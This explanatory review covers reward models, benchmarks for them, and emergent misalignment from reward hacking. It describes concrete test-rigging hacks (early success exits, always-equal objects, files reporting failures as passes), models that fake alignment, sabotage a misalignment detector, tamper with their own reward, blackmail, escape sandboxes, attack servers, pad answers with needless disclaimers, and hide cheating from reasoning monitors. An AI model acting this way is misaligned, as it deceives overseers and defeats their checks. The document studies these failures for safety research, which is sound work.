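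The balance between the two rewards can affect stability as well as accuracy. When the researchers doubled the step scores for one model, training collapsed at the 365th update, within five updates of the first signs of trouble. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so they passed the final check. The process reward model's training data had contained no such repetition. The researchers tried using a detector to deny these solutions credit for their answers, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

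## Testing a reward before training on it

Developers test reward models before training a policy on them, because finding a faulty reward through training is expensive. They usually start by keeping some human comparisons out of the reward model's training data and measuring how often it scores the preferred response higher. This accuracy can't get very high because people disagree too much. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling at 60 to 70 per cent for some older public datasets. A reward model that gets 65 per cent on such a dataset may be nearly as accurate as the labels allow, but it may also have learned the labellers' preference for long answers.

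### Benchmarks with a right answer

To avoid this ceiling, Lambert and colleagues collected pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason. A programming pair, for example, contains a correct program and one with a bug. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. ArmoRM, the reward model that combines 19 scores, came first in 2024. It was right on 96.9 per cent of the ordinary chat pairs and 76.8 per cent of the difficult ones.

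Some of the easy pairs set a strong model's answer against a much weaker model's, so a reward model could pass by recognising the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs, with a small error in one of them. In one example, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the error.

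Liu and colleagues also produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. A comparison is "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The best reward model averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy overall but only 46.6 per cent on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. On the hard mathematics comparisons, it scored 28.4 per cent. One model, SOLAR-10.7B, did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones (69.4 against 57.5 per cent), so it apparently gave plainer answers higher scores.

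In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model usually has to pick one correct response out of four. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Some prompts include precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Others, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

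Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having to pick the right answer out of four instead of two. If a reward model has an independent 90 per cent chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one, it picks the right answer out of four only 73 per cent of the time. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1, with 98.4 for staying on topic but only 66.3 for following precise instructions.

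Scores on RM-Bench have risen considerably since 2024. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on its own system, reports a score of 90.8 for its judge and 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that accuracy no longer cleanly separates leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from the others tested.

### Whether a high score predicts a good policy

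Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose one of 16 answers to each question on seven public tests. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on RewardBench 2.

The relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. They reported the best saved version from each run, so their results don't show any later decline from overoptimisation.

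Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policies trained with them. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models and, to a lesser extent, when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own model, rather than download the finished one.

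Other studies have found similarly weak links:

- Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call their result strong, but it rests on only four reward models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among top models between RewardBench scores and the results of training.
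- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judges that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the other collapsed.

Best-of-n only requires a reward model to rank answers from a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, how far apart the scores are also matters, and the answers change during training.

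### Why a perfect ranking can train a policy slowly

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with equal probability, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model ranks all three correctly but scores them almost alike. Another spreads its scores widely but puts A above B. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number that determines its probability. An update changes that number by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. One update of this size has the following effects:

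| | Narrow scorer | Wide scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.90 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.00007 | 0.127 |
| Probability of C after the update | 33.4% | 39.1% |
| Gain in expected true value | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 37 times as much. A KL penalty does not remove the difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy chooses C 37 per cent of the time under the narrow scorer and 99.9 per cent under the wide one. Accuracy still matters, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the wide scorer had ranked B above C, continued training without a penalty would have led the policy to B, which is worth no more than the average answer before training.

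Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this spread the reward variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is measured over the policy's own responses, so a reward model that gives one policy's responses widely different scores may give another's nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows as the inverse cube root of this variance. Other things being equal, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. For best-of-n sampling, in contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

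They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate one with little variance by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. All rewards had the same overall scale. Four of the six reward models and the gold reward had these properties:

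| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the gold reward and could reverse.

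After one pass, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one built to be accurate and slow, so they do not show that accuracy is generally harmful. In a separate test of public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in gold reward.

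In group-relative training, dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But it would magnify random errors just as much, and groups with identical scores would still provide no training signal. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the training software discarded 35 to 49 per cent of the groups scored by automatic checks because their scores were identical, but none of the groups scored by the judge.

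### Judges that reason before they score

Judges that write out their reasoning often do better on benchmarks than those that give only a score, but this advantage may not last through training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning judges, both built from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges. But on the gold reward, which came from a much larger judge, policies trained with non-reasoning judges fell to very low scores. Those trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and hacked less severely, but they also got worse as training continued.

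One possible cause is that a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had comparable accuracy but judged responses on fundamentally different grounds. *RightDiff* (2026) followed two judges through 200 steps of training, with one rewarded only for choosing the correct winner. Both became about equally good at choosing, but the explanations from the judge rewarded only for its choices matched the real differences between the responses less and less. Such shortcuts remained competitive on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones.

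Training with a judge that gives good verdicts can still have side effects that the judge's benchmark score does not measure. After training with the judge that scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, the policy lost 24 to 38 points on tests where the answer is a short phrase from a passage. It still found the right phrases about as often, but it had begun to put them in full sentences, which lowered its score for matching the expected words.

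### Searching for weaknesses

A stress test changes a response in a known way and checks whether the score changes as it should. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source tool, tests whether the score stays the same when an edit preserves the response's meaning and changes when an edit alters it. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that a grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. If the irrelevant text doesn't lower the score, the developer has found a flaw that a policy could exploit. However, these tests cover only the changes that their designers thought of.

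Searching for the responses with the highest and lowest scores requires fewer guesses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) did this for one-token answers by scoring every token in the vocabulary of each of ten leading reward models. One prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

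Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used 54 versions of such prompts, along with lists of words that experts had linked to "agency" (success, skills) or "communion" (friends, relationships). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

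To see whether human comparisons could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With roughly 100,000 or more, the two came close together, but both still differed from a reward model based on Qwen. A pair trained by another research group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's training method deliberately preserved some of the original models' abilities.

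Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so a benchmark of right and wrong answers would not detect this difference. Christian and colleagues measured the scores of very short answers but did not train policies on them, so the effect on a finished assistant is uncertain. Their findings also complicate the advice to build the reward model and the policy from the same starting model. A shared starting model helps with training, but the two will probably inherit the same preferences, which makes the reward less likely to correct them.

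### Responses that no test contains

Before training, testers can check a reward only on responses that already exist or that they think to search for. Checking every possible response soon becomes impossible as length grows, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers. Sampling from the policy misses rare responses, but training can make a very rare response common even if the reward model overrates it only moderately.

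Developers have to keep testing the reward on the policy's latest responses during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a judge whose reward is its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. If such a judge is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The researchers checked 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a key that the judge had not seen. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. Over 100 steps, its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of hacking. Hacking could still have appeared in a longer run, and this check needs an answer key, which open-ended tasks lack.

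## What models learn when cheating is rewarded

A policy rewarded for rigging a test learns to rig that test, but it may also learn to misbehave more broadly. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example from 2025, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. If cheating on coding tests has a similar effect, an exploitable grader could cause a model to behave badly in areas far removed from programming.

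### From flattery to tampering with the reward

In an early test of this, summarised in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded agreement with the user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They never trained the model on the final task, which gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its own reward.

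The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, where the first model's rate would have produced about 137. Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, and ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

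The researchers made tampering easier by deliberately rewarding dishonesty, telling the model it was in training and giving it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic therefore claimed only that small cheats could in principle lead to tampering, and made no claim about its released models.

### Cheating in real coding environments

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a less artificial test, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's own training of Claude. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways the model could learn about the hacks. Either the system prompt described them, or the model first trained on synthetic documents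 that mentioned them, such as invented articles and research papers, and was then given prompts that didn't mention them.

The three hacks were exiting with a success signal before any test failed, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, and adding a settings file that reports failed tests as passes. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) reuse them in later experiments at Meta, described in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*.

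The model learned to use these hacks through reinforcement learning, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. According to The Decoder, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. In one example, when asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

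Other tests put the model in invented workplaces. In one, it could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain more influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's study with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become misaligned in other ways. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged over six tests. Nearly all of this came from the trading scenario, where its rate was 65 per cent. The largest model barely changed in the version of the study that used prompts. Two of the four models also became more misaligned after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the original study.

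In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so cheating was often the only way to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained on a version of the environment without the loopholes remained less misaligned, which shows that the cheating, and not reinforcement learning on code in general, caused most of the change.

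OpenAI's models showed a weaker effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to hack rewards both scored 0 per cent on the main measure of misalignment, although the o3-mini version sabotaged oversight more often. Learning to hack rewards can therefore lead to other misbehaviour, but how much depends heavily on the model, the training and the test.

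### Why safety training in chat missed the coding tasks

Anthropic tried to repair its misaligned model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

One explanation is that when safety training uses only chat prompts, a policy that behaves well everywhere earns the same reward as one that behaves well only in chat. Whether good behaviour in chat carries over to tasks with tools and files therefore depends on how the model generalises.

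Dubiński and colleagues found that good behaviour may not carry over even from one short prompt to another. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary chat and insecure code. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt looked like code.

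These models learned from fixed examples, not from rewards, so the rates may not apply to reinforcement learning. But the pattern is the same as in Anthropic's study, so good behavior in chat is poor evidence that a model will behave well as an agent. Safety training needs to cover the kinds of task in which the model could have learned to cheat.

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

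Anthropic's 2025 study gave the model descriptions of the hacks. The company's later experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (published 31 August 2026), used flaws that had arisen by accident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments. Models had hacked some of these environments during earlier training, and reviewers had found that the others could be hacked.

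The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and would take potentially harmful actions to do so. In simulations based partly on that summer's security incidents, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and attacked other organisations' systems. It would also alter its own reward function, give advice on biological weapons when a grader favoured it, and evade safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, and none of them behaved as badly.

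Another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk, but the model being tested may have behaved differently than it would on real systems. Its training also contained a much higher proportion of hackable environments than usual. When Anthropic reviewed its normal mix of environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10 per cent, and some of those were broken or misconfigured rather than hackable. The experiment shows that training almost entirely on real environments with accidental flaws can produce a dangerous model, but it does not show how many such flaws a normal training run can contain before the same thing happens.

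### Measuring whether a model pursues reward

A model can hack rewards without thinking about them. For example, it may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit. By contrast, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use "reward-seeking" to mean basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

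The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, give a simple example. A user asked a model late in its training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. Such reasoning is informative when it appears, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down. A model may also distrust a claim about grading in its prompt.

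Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on synthetic documents. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style, such as Python's compact list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If $p_1$ is how often the first copy chooses comprehensions over loops, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does, the measure is

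$$\text{grader gap}=p_1-p_2$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points, which suggests that the copies follow the grader. If they followed the developer, the gap would be negative. If the documents had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small. This makes it unlikely that the grader gap grew simply because later versions were better at learning from documents.

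The model's beliefs about the grader also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish the task without it. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more than the early version's did. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it guesses that the test rewards honesty.

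To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points on the comprehension test, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, had learned hacking less thoroughly, and its gap rose much less. Because even the original gpt-oss-120b had a sizeable gap, the measure is better for comparing versions of one model than for deciding whether a model is a reward-seeker.

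### Bad character or love of reward

There are at least two explanations for why misbehaviour spreads. The first is that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad people, so training a model to cheat makes it act more like a bad person in general. The second is that the model learns to pursue whatever earns reward, and does harm when harm raises its score.

The two explanations make different predictions. A model with a bad character would lie about its goals or help criminals even when it has nothing to gain. A reward-seeker would cheat when it expects the grader not to notice, and behave honestly when it believes the grader rewards honesty.

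Anthropic's 2025 model fits the first explanation better, since nothing rewarded it for plotting against the company. OpenAI's research also offers some support for this explanation. The version of GPT-4o that had learned to hack showed more activity in an internal feature associated with a toxic persona, even though its answers scored as aligned. The o3 results and Anthropic's model from the 80 environments fit the second explanation better. Both explanations could be true of the same model, but developers need to know which is stronger because the fixes differ. Changing what cheating means to the model should help if the first explanation is right, but a model that seeks reward will remain a problem wherever the grader is wrong.

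### Preventing hacks

The most direct fix is to remove opportunities to cheat, but Anthropic's account of its own efforts shows how hard this is at scale. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required each repaired environment to pass it again. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

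Developers can also run a monitor during training and subtract a penalty when it detects a hack. The trouble is that a monitor with a blind spot turns the blind spot into the best strategy. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, illustrate this with a toy task. A model gets 1 point for naming the colour of a banana and, because of a flaw in the reward, another 0.1 for an emphatic word. The monitor recognises "actually" but not "indeed". The last column shows the effect of a penalty of 0.5:

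| Answer | Original reward | Detected | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

The policy that Ward and colleagues trained with penalties learned to write "indeed" every time. The same thing happened in a more realistic task, in which Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and submit a test with each solution. The monitor could detect when the model rewrote the test so that it passed automatically. Under the penalty, the model stopped doing that, but in about 26 per cent of its attempts it removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test. The monitor missed this change, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the hacking had stopped.

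### Penalising what a model admits

A model's written reasoning often reveals its intentions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that reading this reasoning caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks than watching the model's actions alone. When Baker and colleagues used such a monitor to penalise reasoning that mentioned a plan to cheat, the model learned to hide its intent.

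Penalizing a model when its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can teach it to hide the plan, because the penalty applies to the admission and not to the cheating. Suppose a success earns 1 point and an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.1. Cheating also earns 1 point, but the monitor deducts 1 point if the reasoning reveals the plan. Open cheating then earns 0, while hidden cheating still earns 1. Training therefore reinforces hidden cheating, and the developer can no longer detect it from the reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that sounds honest creates the same incentive, since the model can write the approved words and cheat anyway.

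For this reason, many developers try to keep the model's reasoning out of the reward altogether. In 2026, Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally included the reasoning in the reward, and it added technical safeguards to reduce the risk.

A model's reasoning may not reveal cheating even when training leaves the reasoning alone. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on exploitable coding tasks without rewarding concealment. In about 30 per cent of the hacks by two Qwen models, and nearly all of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the reasoning either left out the hack or presented it as legitimate. The absence of an admission is therefore weak evidence that a model was honest, although an admission is strong evidence that it cheated.

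### Storing the hack where it can be removed

Gradient routing uses a monitor without letting it affect the reward. Ward and colleagues add two small sets of new parameters to a model, one to keep and one to discard. The model uses both while it writes training answers. Answers the monitor does not flag update both sets, while flagged answers update only the set to be discarded, with double strength. The developers delete that set after training.

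In the arithmetic task, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts while it still had both sets of parameters. Deleting one set reduced all kinds of hacking to close to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without the routing, deleting the same parameters left a hacking rate of about 22 per cent, so the deletion alone does not explain the result.

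The model also did not learn hacks that the monitor could not detect, probably because the detectable hack still earned full reward during training and finding another would have gained little. Penalizing the detectable hack would strongly encourage the model to find others that the monitor misses.

The full method also trains the set to be kept on its own in a similar environment that offers no way to cheat, which developers may not always have. Ward and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only with models of up to 8 billion parameters and simple monitors with known blind spots. They measured whether the hack survived but did not measure how well the method prevents the wider misalignment that Anthropic found.

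### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, even if the model still learns the hack. Developers add a sentence to the training prompt that permits exploiting the grader, then remove it after training. This should work if the misbehaviour spreads because cheating teaches the model to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so it can learn the hack without learning to be that kind of assistant.

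In Anthropic's 2025 study, permission to cheat almost completely removed the blatant misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect with inoculated models that cheated in nearly every attempt by the end of training but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. When a model learns from examples, the method can also keep it from learning to cheat. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a model that trained on examples of cheating, with prompts that asked for it, and did not learn to cheat.

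One objection to inoculation is that it permits the behavior developers want to prevent. It can also make hacking worse in the short term, because Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to hack soonest when the prompt encouraged it. A model that spends its training cheating learns less about solving the task.

A flawed grader rewards cheating whatever the prompt says, so if a model cheats despite a stern warning, training rewards it for disobeying. Developers should still fix any hack they know about. Anthropic uses inoculation as a backstop for hacks it has missed, so the fair comparison is between undetected hacks that the prompt allows and undetected hacks that it forbids.

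A more serious worry is that the misalignment may only be dormant. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the inoculation. Even harmless prompts of a similar form, or prompts with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehavior. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the risk may be lower there. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation, but they ran each prompt only once and used a KL penalty that they later suspected of reducing misalignment in every run.

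Jose and Stastny also asked whether a model could be inoculated in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine scores, so if the documents made no difference, the probability that these four runs would score highest is 0.008.

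In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did lead the cheating model to hold those opinions. So the documents could create a new association, even though they could not undo the existing one between cheating and bad character. A model's stated opinion of cheating does not reliably predict what it will learn from cheating.

### Character training and more varied safety training

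If cheating harms a model's character, a stronger character might resist it. To test this, Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They used synthetic documents and worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning with an AI judge. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

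In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60 per cent by then and roughly matched the original by step 120. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise further, but the rate still reached 65 per cent.

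Character training also changed how the models justified harmful answers. The trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", before giving 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. The trained models had kept their principles in some form but learned to argue around them.

The second experiment used exploitable coding environments. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with character training also learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks. Some effect of the character training lasted, since these models still cheated less on written tasks unlike the coding environments. Kutasov and colleagues had found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour helped it generalise,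 but in this experiment giving reasons for the rules made little difference once breaking them was rewarded.

Safety training looks more promising when it runs alongside the other tasks and resembles them. Anthropic found that environments designed to teach aligned behaviour could substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. These environments change what the model is rewarded for, whereas a character taught beforehand can be eroded by later training that rewards the opposite behaviour.

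### What the 2026 incidents show about rewards

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. They did so even though, as Khursheed and colleagues note, they had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. An evaluation does not update a model, so the incident shows a tendency the agents already had, but it does not show which rewards produced it. Reward hacking is a plausible cause, because Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments produced similar behaviour in a simulation, but there could be other causes.

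Anthropic's own incidents show how hard it is to trace such behaviour to a reward. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository during a cybersecurity exercise that was mistakenly connected to the real internet. Its reasoning still described everything as simulated. In August, the company suspected that flawed training environments were partly to blame.

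Anthropic's later analysis of four incidents described the models' faults as biased reasoning about whether the targets were real and a reckless determination to finish the task. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. The biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not reward it directly. Adding more alignment environments made it rarer. The models also never pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise, which fits recklessness better than a general shift toward bad character.

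A monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the model's argument that the targets were simulated persuaded the monitor too. Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar when their models learned from rewards to justify getting around the rules.

Most of these experiments did not use the models that people use. Researchers gave the models descriptions of hacks, concentrated their training on broken environments or left out safety training, to make the effect large enough to study. Public Claude models did not behave like the reward-seeker in the same simulations, and the o3 versions with growing grader gaps had not yet had any safety training. Released models do have related weaknesses. Hu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten pieces of code from a small model that had learned to hack, as examples to work from. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed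 hacks in 84.9 per cent of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4 per cent. Neither model received further training, so even a released model's hack may come from the code it was shown and be weak evidence of what its training rewarded.
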